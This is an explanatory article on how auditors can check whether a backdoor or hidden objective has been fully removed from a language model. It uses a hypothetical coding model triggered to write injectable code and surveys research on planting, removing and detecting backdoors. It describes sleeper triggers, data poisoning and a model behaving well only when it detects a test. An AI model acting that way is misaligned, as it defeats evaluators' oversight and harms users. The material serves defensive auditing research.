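# How Auditors Can Tell Whether a Hidden Behavior Has Been Fully Removed from an AI Model

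## What it means to remove a hidden behavior

A hidden behavior is something an AI model does under some conditions but that ordinary use and testing do not show. Someone may have planted it on purpose, or training may have produced it by accident. When auditors find such a behavior and repair the model, the repair may be incomplete, because one behavior can have several causes inside the model, and removing one can leave the others active.

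In a hypothetical case, a software company uses a language model to write code. Whenever a prompt mentions the year 2027 or Merrow Shipping, one of the company's clients, the model writes code with a security flaw. The code puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so an intruder can type a command instead of a name. The auditors will discover that the year triggers this behavior, but they don't suspect that the client's name does too.

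### The basic terms

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on additional data to adapt it to a narrower job, as when the software company trained a general model on its own code. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) expresses the effect of fine-tuning on one table as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W_ref is the table before fine-tuning and W is the table after. In the coding model, most of ΔW relates to the company's house style. ΔW also contains whatever ties 2027 to flawed code, but the numbers responsible aren't labeled.

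The model's weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next, but the numbers it computes between prompt and answer change. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these numbers activations. "Write a login page" and "Write a login page for our 2027 launch" pass through the same weights but produce different activations. An auditor can subtract one set of activations from the other to see at which stages of the computation the year makes a difference.

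A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular feature of the input, the trigger, switches on. In the coding model, 2027 is a trigger and the flawed code is what it switches on. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, set out how an attacker plants one through training data. The attacker picks a trigger t, a rule g(x, t) that works the trigger into an ordinary prompt x, and an unwanted answer y\*. The training set then holds ordinary pairs (x, y) alongside poisoned pairs (g(x, t), y\*), and training looks for the weights θ that minimize

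−Σ log p(answer | prompt, θ)

summed over all the pairs together. In words, training makes every listed answer more probable after its prompt. The formula treats both sorts of pair alike, so the model learns "sound code normally, flawed code for 2027" in the same way as it learns anything else.

A trigger can be something other than a word. Iwahana and colleagues mention writing styles and sentence patterns, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a set of short strings scattered over a conversation, or even by fine-tuning the model again. Definitions differ on how rare a trigger has to be. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), requires a trigger to be rare in normal operation, since users would otherwise grow suspicious. *ConfGuard* (2025) also counts backdoors triggered by common words,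 which users set off without knowing it. The client's name falls somewhere between the two, because it almost never comes up in general testing but the team that works for Merrow Shipping types it every day.

A sleeper behavior is a backdoor triggered by a sign of deployment or of a later date, so the model behaves well in training and testing. For example, if a company tested a model in 2026 using prompts dated 2026, the year 2027 could be the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues made the idea widely known with their 2024 sleeper agents study. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the aim of backdoor attackers generally as a behavior that standard evaluation misses and that someone can activate after release.

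A hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues and does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains secret loyalty to a particular country into models for auditors to practice on. Such a goal is not tied to a single output, so a loyal model might slant a news summary in one conversation and leave out an inconvenient fact in another.

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. If the auditors write 100 coding requests, add the year 2027 to each, and get flawed code 96 times, the rate is 0.96. Khilar reports it alongside clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, because a backdoor that spoils ordinary work is easy to notice. Each attack success rate applies only to a particular trigger. The auditors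 can measure the rate for 2027 because they know about that trigger, but the rate may be just as high for one that nobody has thought to test, such as Merrow Shipping.

### An audit in five steps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as the word is generally used, as a formal review of whether an organization or system meets some standard. The work discussed here is closer to what Sheshadri and colleagues call alignment auditing, which means investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. When an investigation finds something, it goes through five steps: notice, explain, remove, test again, and declare.

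The audit of the coding model starts when a customer reports a hole in a login page. Auditors could also have found the fault themselves, using tools that either prompt the model and read its answers or read its activations. At this point they know only that something is wrong, and they still have to find out what. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) makes the same distinction for hidden objectives, separating whether a model has one from what it is.

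To explain the fault, the auditors take the prompt that produced the flawed code and change one thing at a time. The code is still flawed when they switch to another programming language or cut half the prompt, but it is sound when they replace 2027 with 2026. After a few hundred trials, they conclude that prompts that name 2027 lead to flawed code. This is true, and it accounts for every failure they have seen. But by now they also assume that no other prompts lead to flawed code, which the trials have not shown.

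Removal is any change to the model meant to end the behavior, whether by further training, editing weights or disabling components. The auditors choose further training. They collect prompts that mention 2027, pair each with sound code, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Iwahana and colleagues use the same method to try to remove a backdoor whose trigger they know. The training makes the model more likely to write sound code after those prompts. None of the prompts mention Merrow Shipping, so the training would weaken the client trigger only by luck.

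Then they test the model again, with new prompts that name 2027 and with a few thousand ordinary requests. The attack success rate has fallen from 0.96 to 0, and the model's code for ordinary requests is as good as before.

Finally, the auditors declare in a signed statement that the model no longer has the hidden behavior. The statement may go into a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The earlier steps deal with what the auditors observed, but the declaration also covers every prompt that nobody tried. After measuring an attack success rate near zero for t = 2027, the auditors are asserting that it is near zero for all t.

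Auditors cannot close that gap by testing every possible trigger. Khilar's models read text as tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand, and Khilar's sample trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length, not counting triggers that are styles, topics or scattered strings. Support for the declaration has to come from grounds for thinking that the search would have found other triggers if they existed, or from knowledge of how the behavior arises inside the model.

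### How one behavior can have several mechanisms

A mechanism is one way a hidden behavior comes about. The coding model, as described so far, has two triggers for the same behavior, the year and the client. The auditors removed only the year trigger, so a retest with the year 2027 will pass however often they repeat it, even though the client can still trigger the behavior.

The term "multi-trigger" can be misleading. *Lethe* (2025) applies it to attacks that embed two or more independent triggers, yet one of its examples is a backdoor that activates only when all of its trigger words are present. A model that needs both 2027 and Merrow Shipping in the same prompt has one backdoor, and making either term ineffective disables it. The coding model has two backdoors, each with its own trigger, so disabling one leaves the other. Triggers can also be hard to count. Khilar thinks it plausible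 that training in one trigger makes near variants of it effective too, so "FY27" or "two thousand twenty-seven" may work even though no attacker planted them. An auditor who trains only against the exact digits may leave these variants working, and whether they count as separate triggers or as part of the original is partly a matter of convention.

A single trigger can also work through several internal pathways. Suppose that one group of components in the coding model reacts to the digits 2027, another reacts to anything that suggests a date after the model's release, and either group is enough to produce the flaw. If auditors disable only the first group, the second can still produce the flaw. This is easier to catch than a second trigger, because the auditors already have the input that exposes it. If the second pathway runs at full strength, the model will show the flaw when they retest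 it on 2027, and they will know the removal is incomplete. But they may miss the pathway if it is weak, or if it takes over only with certain wordings or in long prompts that the retest doesn't include.

Different triggers can also share part of a pathway. The year and the client might start in separate places and then run through the same machinery to spoil the code. Cutting the shared part would disable both triggers, including the one nobody knew about. Iwahana and colleagues base a defense on this possibility. They plant a backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train it away to damage whatever an unknown backdoor shares with it. This is reasonable to try, but an auditor who relies on it has to show that the two backdoors share machinery in the model being audited.

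The third possibility is that one goal produces many behaviors. Suppose that, instead of a planted rule about years or clients, training left the coding model with a goal of keeping a way into other people's systems. Flawed login pages would be one result, but the model might also approve a colleague's unsafe code in review, recommend a weak password policy, or talk a user out of a security check. Corrective training on login pages discourages only one of these behaviors and leaves the goal intact. Searching for more triggers would be a mistake, because the next sign of trouble may not involve flawed code at all. Passing a retest is also weaker evidence of removal than it would be for a planted rule, because a model that pursues a goal and can tell a test from real use has a reason to behave well in the test.

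These cases can look identical from the outside. The login page has a security flaw, the auditors find that the year 2027 triggers it, they train the behavior away, and the flaw doesn't appear when they retest.

### Three claims an auditor might sign

The weakest useful claim is that the known trigger no longer works. To support it, auditors test the model on new prompts that contain the trigger, preferably in several wordings. The attack success rate should be no higher than the rate at which a comparable model that never had the backdoor writes flawed code. The test takes little effort, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. This claim is true of the coding model on the day of the declaration.

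A stronger statement is that a search of stated quality finds nothing. The quality has to be stated because a careless search finds nothing too. Auditors should report which tools they used, for how long, with what access, and, most importantly, how often the same search finds a hidden behavior that is there. They can measure this by planting faults, known as seeded controls, in copies of the model and counting the share that the search finds, which is its detection rate. If they plant ten triggers in ten copies of the coding model and the search recovers eight, readers can judge how much weight to give "we found nothing". The statement can still be true while the Merrow Shipping trigger still works. It also depends on the planted triggers being about as hard to find as the real one, and people tend to plant the kinds of triggers they have thought of.

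The strongest statement is that nothing is left in the weights from which the behavior could return. Unlike the other two, it concerns what the model contains rather than what it does. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, makes the same distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs, and stresses that a model is not a database from which someone can delete an entry. The corrective training on 2027 may have removed the link between the year and the flaw, or it may have left the link in place and added a second habit that blocks it. Jain and colleagues called this sort of thin layer a "wrapper" in a passage quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).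 If a customer later fine-tunes the coding model on its own files, that training may remove the wrapper.

The strongest statement is harder to make precise than it looks. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, defines the ideal result as p\*, the output distribution of a model retrained without the unwanted data, and scores a repaired model by the distance D(p_u, p\*) between its output distribution p_u and p\*. This distance compares only outputs, so a model with a perfect wrapper could score zero. Retraining without the unwanted data also requires someone to know which data those are. The company could delete every example that mentions 2027, train a new model from scratch at great expense, and still get the client trigger back because the Merrow Shipping examples were left in the training data.

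Saying that a removed behavior can't return should mean that it comes back no more readily in the repaired model than in a clean reference model, which is a comparable model known never to have had the behavior. It can't mean that nobody could ever teach the behavior again, because any model able to write good code can learn to write bad code. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), which deals with image generators, lists as an unresolved limitation that methods for erasing a concept offer no general guarantee against someone who trains it back in directly.

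How much an auditor needs to claim depends on what happens to the model next. Ren and colleagues make this point about unlearning, where data protection law may require real removal but suppression may suffice for filtering harmful knowledge. If the software company keeps the coding model on its own servers and never trains it again, a dormant link to 2027 that no prompt can activate does little harm, and a good search may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, the dormant link matters much more because others could reactivate it by fine-tuning. The client trigger matters in both cases because it was never dormant, and the next request from the Merrow Shipping team will set it off.

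## Experiments that remove one of several planted backdoors

In the audit of the coding model, nobody could test how the corrective training on 2027 had affected the Merrow Shipping trigger, because they didn't know this second trigger existed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting every backdoor themselves. They put several into one model, remove one, and measure the attack success rates of the rest.

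### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment of this kind, which used eight backdoors in four pairs. The first pair switches the model's output from English to French or German, and the second makes the text that follows positive or negative in tone. The third makes the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the fourth puts everything in capitals or lower case. Each trigger is three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

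The six models are a smaller and a larger one from each of three families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and the English-French Gaperon. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing each model's training on ordinary web pages. For each backdoor, they altered one page in a hundred, cutting the text after 25 to 50 words, adding the trigger, and continuing with the planted behavior. Most of the backdoors worked after fifty training steps.

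To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained a copy of the model for another 20 steps on web pages. One page in a hundred contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the page's own next words, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. None of the pages contained the other seven triggers. They then added each trigger in turn to 1,000 new texts and counted how often the planted behavior followed.

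Any further training can make a model forget things it learned recently, which would look the same as if removing one backdoor had weakened another. The researchers therefore trained a control copy on web pages without triggers. Its backdoors stayed as strong as before, so the changes in the other copies came from the removals.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (a parameter is a single weight), the removals carried over very unevenly:

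| Backdoor removed | Effect on the French backdoor | Effect on the fixed-sentence backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| French | Removed directly | Little or none |
| German | Suppressed | Little or none |
| Capitals or lower case | Suppressed | Little or none |
| Positive or negative tone | Much weaker effect | Little or none |
| "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Much weaker effect | Unequal between the two |
| "MY NAME IS BOB" | Almost none | Unequal between the two |
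| None (control) | None | None |

Training the model to ignore the German trigger also stopped it from switching to French, as did training it to ignore either case trigger. Most of these effects were mutual. For example, removing a language backdoor also weakened the case backdoors.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, triggered by BOB and ALICE, still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed any one of the other six backdoors, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general change in behavior does. Removing that mechanism would then disturb parts that other backdoors use, while removing those backdoors would leave enough of it intact for the fixed-sentence backdoor to work. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it. A model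 may also learn to repeat one short sentence more firmly than it learns to write in French, because the sentence is the same every time.

### What predicts whether a removal carries over

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing backdoor A also suppresses backdoor B when it changes the model in nearly the same way as removing B would. To test this, they define the Cross Activation Shift Distance, which compares two removals component by component. The components are the attention heads, which carry information between words, and the MLP blocks, which process the information at each word.

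The calculation starts with a set of texts that end in B's trigger. The researchers run these through the model before and after removing B, and record how far each component's activation moves on average. This gives a list with one number per component. They make a second list in the same way for the removal of A, still using texts that end in B's trigger. The distance between the two removals is

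CASD(A, B) = Σ |d_A(ℓ) − d_B(ℓ)|

where d_A(ℓ) is how far removing A moves component ℓ, d_B(ℓ) is how far removing B moves it, and the sum runs over all components.

Suppose a model had only three components, and removing backdoor B changed them by 0.40, 0.10 and 0. If removing backdoor A changed them by 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the distance between the two sets of changes would be 0.10, and B would probably stop working too. If removing A changed them by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the distance would be 0.47, and B would probably survive.

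The measure fits the results well. In the larger Llama model, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended at a distance below 300, and the others stayed well above that. Across all the backdoors in that model, the average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. It was also high in the other Llama model and in both Qwen models, but it fell to 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The clear gap between the final distances is more convincing than these correlations, which overstate the amount of evidence because they pool many training steps from the same few runs.

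The relationship looks like a threshold. As a removal proceeds, the other backdoor keeps working at nearly full strength until the distance reaches a critical value, and then it fails abruptly. Removals also carried over more strongly when training was more intensive, with a higher learning rate (which sets how much each step changes the weights) or a larger share of training pages containing the trigger. Auditors who end training as soon as the known trigger stops working may therefore stop before a second backdoor would also have failed.

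Auditors can't use the distance to check for a backdoor they haven't found, because calculating it for B requires B's trigger and a copy of the model with B removed. For the coding model, they would need to know about the Merrow Shipping backdoor before they could test whether the training on 2027 had affected it. The measure also compares how far each component moves but not in which direction, so two removals that change the model differently can get identical scores.

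### Shared and duplicated parts inside the model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the Gaperon models, helps explain why the French and German backdoors tend to fail together. It reports that the attention heads that respond to these triggers overlap substantially with the heads that represent the output language in ordinary text. If two triggers rely on the same heads, a change to those heads can disable both.

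The overlap is only partial, though. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows that in the larger Gaperon model, the French trigger's signal stays separate from the ordinary language signal until the final layer, where the model treats the two alike. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the French and German triggers share some internal features in that model but have separate ones in the smaller Gaperon model.

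A single backdoor can also have duplicate pathways. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, started with a backdoored Llama 2 model and undid the poisoned training in one part of the network at a time. The backdoor kept working when they did this in all the attention layers, but stopped when they did it in all the MLP blocks. Undoing the training in fewer than twelve consecutive MLP blocks was not enough, wherever those blocks were. The backdoor also still worked after they shuffled the poisoned changes between blocks. An auditor who found and disabled a few responsible blocks would have identified a real cause of the behavior without stopping it.

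### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

If removing one backdoor can disable another, a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it to disable a hidden one. Iwahana and colleagues use this idea in their dummy backdoor. Most of their tests concern jailbreaks, in which a trigger makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The researchers first checked whether different jailbreak triggers have similar effects inside a model. For each trigger, they took 50 prompts, subtracted the activations without the trigger from the activations with it, and averaged the differences to find the direction in which the trigger pushes the activations at each layer. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two nonsense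 strings or two literary styles, scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a nonsense string and a literary style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The activations might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. To test this, the researchers compared the triggers with a jailbreak that needs no backdoor, a string of characters that an optimization program finds by trial and error. They chose 16 prompts on which this string and two backdoor triggers all produced nearly the same answer. The activations from the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the string. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the backdoors have more in common than their output.

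The defense has two stages. The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful prompts that contain a trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. This training also includes harmful prompts without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't learn to answer harmful prompts in general. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on 200 prompts with the same trigger, now paired with refusals. The procedure takes less than nine minutes on a single graphics processor.

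The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that contained an unknown backdoor when the defender received it. The middle column gives the rates when the researchers left out the dummy and only trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | Before | After refusal training alone | After planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
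| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular question pattern | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The second stage of the defense is itself a form of refusal training, which might have lowered the rates without the dummy, but refusal training alone lowered them much less. The defense also worked in a test unrelated to refusals, where the unknown trigger made the model get school mathematics problems wrong. Removing a dummy with the same effect raised the Llama model's accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% on problems with no trigger.

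The method also worked on several unknown backdoors at once. The researchers trained models with all three jailbreak triggers from the table and the dummy, then removed only the dummy. In the Llama model, the rates for the three unknown triggers fell from 83%, 96% and 66% to 0%, 3% and 0%. Results were similar for the Qwen and Mistral models, where no unknown trigger had a rate above about 4% after the removal. Each jailbreak figure comes from a single training run and 99 test prompts, so the true rate could be a few percent even where the measured rate is 0%.

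The results also suggest that similar triggers are not fully separate. When the Llama model contained only the nonsense-string backdoor, harmful prompts with "BadMagic" got past its refusals 33% of the time, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger, even though the model had not yet been trained to respond to "BadMagic". When the model contained only the Shakespearean backdoor, the figure for "BadMagic" was 9%. The model seems to have learned to respond partly to odd strings in general, which would make one odd string a good substitute for another.

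### When the two backdoors do different things

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. They also tested a case where the defender guesses the goal wrong. The unknown backdoor was still a jailbreak, but the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult. Removing the dummy lowered the jailbreak rate from 80% to 62% in the Llama model and from 83% to 48% in the Qwen model. In the Mistral model, the rate went from 83% to 84%.

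In all three models, the dummy's rate fell from about 100% to 2% or less. A defender sees only this rate, which looks equally good whether or not the unknown backdoor has survived. The same problem arises whenever auditors remove a backdoor they know about.

The assumption is easier to meet when auditors have already found one trigger. The coding model's auditors know that 2027 leads to flawed database code, so they can build a dummy that produces the same flaw. The experiments give some reason to expect that removing the dummy would also weaken any other triggers for that flaw, including Merrow Shipping. They give much less reason to expect that it would affect a backdoor that does something else, such as leaking passwords.

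Two other studies suggest that removing one backdoor can remove another even when their aims differ. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with a model in which an attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made answers begin with "Aha". They planted two triggers of their own, both making the model reply "What can I say", and added a training term that pulled the internal effects of these two triggers together. The attacker's trigger then began to act like theirs. When they trained the model to answer normally after their own triggers, the attacker's backdoor largely disappeared too. Across their experiments, the attack success rate after treatment averaged 4.41%.

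*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The researchers planted a new backdoor on top of an unrelated older one and then trained the new one away. The older backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when they trained the model simply to continue with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 cases when they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the planted instruction. They propose that the model recognizes both triggers in a shared step, and that the new backdoor overwrites what follows that step.

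The order of planting may explain why these results differ from the failed test with the insult. In that test, the researchers trained the dummy and the jailbreak into the model at the same time, and both worked at full strength until the removal. In the other two studies, the defender's backdoor came later and could take over the older one's trigger. No study has yet compared the two orders with everything else held the same. If the final cleanup after overwriting is incomplete, the old trigger may also produce the defender's planted behavior.

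These experiments show that removing one backdoor can also suppress others, so auditors who find no second trigger afterwards can't tell whether there never was one or whether their training suppressed it. The training may also have weakened a second trigger without disabling it, so that it works on one prompt in fifty instead of nine in ten and a short test misses it. It therefore makes sense to search for other triggers before the removal, when they are still at full strength, as well as after it. Because the effect on other backdoors is so uneven, auditors can't assume that removing the known one also removed any they haven't tested.

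Suppression may also be temporary. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. measured only how their models behaved after the removal, and did not retrain them to see whether the suppressed backdoors would return quickly.

### Whether planted backdoors stand in for independent ones

The eight backdoors in the experiment by Bouger and colleagues are very similar. In the Llama and Qwen models, the same people planted them in the same training run, at the same rate, with triggers of the same form. In a real model, a second backdoor might come from another attacker, another dataset or an accident of training. If removal carries over from one backdoor to another only because they are so similar, the results provide little evidence about such a model.

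The most obvious worry, which the researchers raise themselves, is that a model trained to ignore one run of three unusual words may learn to ignore any such run. This could be part of the explanation but not all of it, because the BOB and ALICE backdoors survived even though their triggers have the same form. The researchers also tried replacing the trigger for positive tone with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. One pair of backdoors isn't enough to show how much the form matters, especially since these two had only a limited effect on each other before the trigger was changed.

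When the backdoors were planted seems to matter less. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the later lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors. The dummy method also worked when the defender planted the dummy in a finished model, so removing one backdoor can affect another that was planted at a different time.

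A more serious concern is that removal may depend on how the backdoor was planted. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* trained backdoors into separate copies of a Qwen model, using different triggers and behaviors, and found five internal features that recurred across several of the copies. For a backdoor that was planted by fine-tuning and made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, suppressing one of these features cut the attack success rate by 96%. When the same behavior was planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing that feature cut the rate by only 42%, and none of the other four did better. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report success rates below 10% for the backdoors they treated, including some planted by weight editing. Their treatment retrains the model, which may reach mechanisms that suppressing a single feature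 does not affect.

Some evidence suggests that even backdoors planted together may have separate mechanisms. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three triggers in one model, the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". Each worked about as well as it did alone. For example, "James Bond" succeeded 88% of the time alongside the others and 89% alone. The researchers infer that the triggers occupy distinct regions inside the model. But three triggers that activate the same mechanism could also work side by side without interfering with each other. Only removing one of them and testing the other two would show whether they are separate.

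The same study found clear signs of sharing among similar triggers. After training on "James Bond" alone, the single word "James" triggered the behavior 43% of the time. Adding triggers that the model represents in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar", raised the figure to 71%. Two similar triggers may therefore be easier to remove together than two unrelated ones, such as a year and a client's name.

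None of these experiments includes an attacker who knows about the defense. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. both point out that such an attacker could design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from the usual ones. The experiments also don't cover hidden objectives or behaviors that arose by accident, since the researchers designed examples or edits to produce every backdoor.

Auditors can still measure how much training against one trigger weakens others in the model they are auditing. Before training against 2027, the coding model's auditors could plant several extra triggers for the same flaw in a copy of the model, some by fine-tuning and some by editing weights. These might include another client's name, a writing style and a phrase split across the prompt. The auditors would then train the copy against 2027 alone and test the extra triggers. If the other client's name still produced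 flawed code, they would have good reason to think that a trigger like Merrow Shipping could survive the same training.

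## Tests for what is left in the weights after removal

Even when the attack success rate for 2027 is zero, the coding model may still contain a blocked link between the year and the flaw. To look beyond the outputs, auditors can find the components that carry the backdoor and disable them, or train the repaired model on a few examples of the old behavior and see how quickly it returns.

### Switching off the neurons that carry a backdoor

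In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of neurons whose removal disables a backdoor. Here, a neuron is any part of the model that computes a single number from the activations it receives. They planted three kinds of backdoor in two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. A phrase of mock Latin made the model refuse ordinary requests, the letters "cf" made it answer harmful ones, and rewriting a news item as poetry made it misclassify the item's topic.

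The search gives every neuron a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and all the switches start at 1. The researchers then run 100 examples through the model, with and without the trigger, and adjust the switches while leaving the weights alone. Training works by small adjustments, which a switch with only two positions can't make. The program therefore keeps a value between 0 and 1 for each switch, adjusts that value, and rounds it whenever it runs the model. In simplified form, the adjustments minimize

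D(M′(x), M(x)) + D(M′(g(x, t)), M(x)) + λ × (share of neurons switched off)

where M is the backdoored model, M′ is the same model with some neurons off, g(x, t) is the prompt x with the trigger added, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The D(M′(x), M(x)) term keeps ordinary answers as they were. The D(M′(g(x, t)), M(x)) term pushes the answer to a triggered prompt toward the answer that the model gives without the trigger. The λ term keeps the number of disabled neurons small.

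The table gives attack success rates before and after the researchers disabled the neurons they found, both on prompts like those used to plant the backdoor and on prompts from a different dataset.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons disabled | Similar prompts | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
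| Llama, wrong topic | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen, wrong topic | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The models lost little ability. After the researchers removed the Llama refusal backdoor, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 72.5% to 72.0%, and no score in any of the six cases fell by much more than three points. These checks matter because a broken model also has a low attack success rate. When the researchers left out the rounding step, the attack success rate for the Llama refusal backdoor was still 0%, but the mathematics score was also 0%.

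The same work shows how much of a backdoor can stay behind. Yu and colleagues also found that about 1.7% of the model's neurons could run the Llama refusal backdoor with everything else switched off. Removing only 0.42% of the model's neurons stopped the backdoor. At least three-quarters of the larger set must therefore still be in the cleaned model. Many of those neurons probably do ordinary language work as well, so their presence isn't alarming in itself. But a backdoor needs all of its parts, and removing one stops it even though the others remain.

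### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit the weights themselves. Their method, NEEDLE, is based on the idea that a trigger pushes the model's activations in a consistent direction, as Iwahana and colleagues also found. To estimate that direction, they run 100 prompts with and without the trigger, average each set's activations at each layer over the model's responses, and subtract one average from the other. After some cleanup, this gives a direction b of length 1 for each layer.

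A layer passes on its results by multiplying its internal numbers by a table of weights W. The amount it writes in the backdoor direction depends only on the product bᵀW, so an edit that makes this product zero leaves the layer unable to write anything in that direction. The simplest such edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

For instance, if b pointed along the first coordinate of the activations, the edit would set the first row of W to zero and leave the other rows unchanged.

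In practice, the simple edit damages something else. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, and in one test on a Gemma model, removing b outright raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions as well, by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with ones it answered. It then makes the change along u, the part of b that lies outside those four directions:

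W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still makes bᵀW′ zero but leaves what the layer writes in the refusal directions unchanged. The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order, remeasuring the activations after each edit and correcting any drift in the refusal directions. In the same Gemma test, the full procedure cut the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, with 200 triggered prompts per backdoor. NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.67% in the Gemma model and from 99.08% to 5% in the Qwen model. Average ability fell by 0.48% and 0.72%, respectively. The highest remaining attack success rate was 15.5%, for a backdoor that made the Qwen model refuse ordinary requests. Because the planted behavior was a refusal, much of it lay in the directions that NEEDLE protects.

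One of the six closely resembles the backdoor in the coding model. The words "Current year: 2027." made the model insert a line with a secret key into any code it wrote. NEEDLE reduced the rate of these insertions to 0% in both models. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 general prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. The models probably learned to ignore the trigger only in general conversation, where this backdoor had never been active.

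NEEDLE does not edit the first eleven layers, so anything there that responds to the trigger may survive. Editing every layer lowered the rate at which one Gemma backdoor still fired from 3% to 0%, but it also raised the model's loss of ability from about 0.2% to 4%.

Neither method needs the poisoned training data or a clean reference model, but both need the trigger. SafeSeek uses triggered prompts to train its switches, and NEEDLE uses them to calculate b. The coding model's auditors could apply either method to the 2027 trigger. The Merrow Shipping trigger would stop working only to the extent that it depended on the same neurons or direction.

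### When other components compensate

In an ablation, researchers disable a component to see what changes. A component of a language model can matter even if ablating it doesn't change the output, because other components often make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

Wang and colleagues (2022) described an early case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of disabling these heads. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Disabling all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. When the researchers disabled the backups too, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of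 the damage from disabling each head alone.

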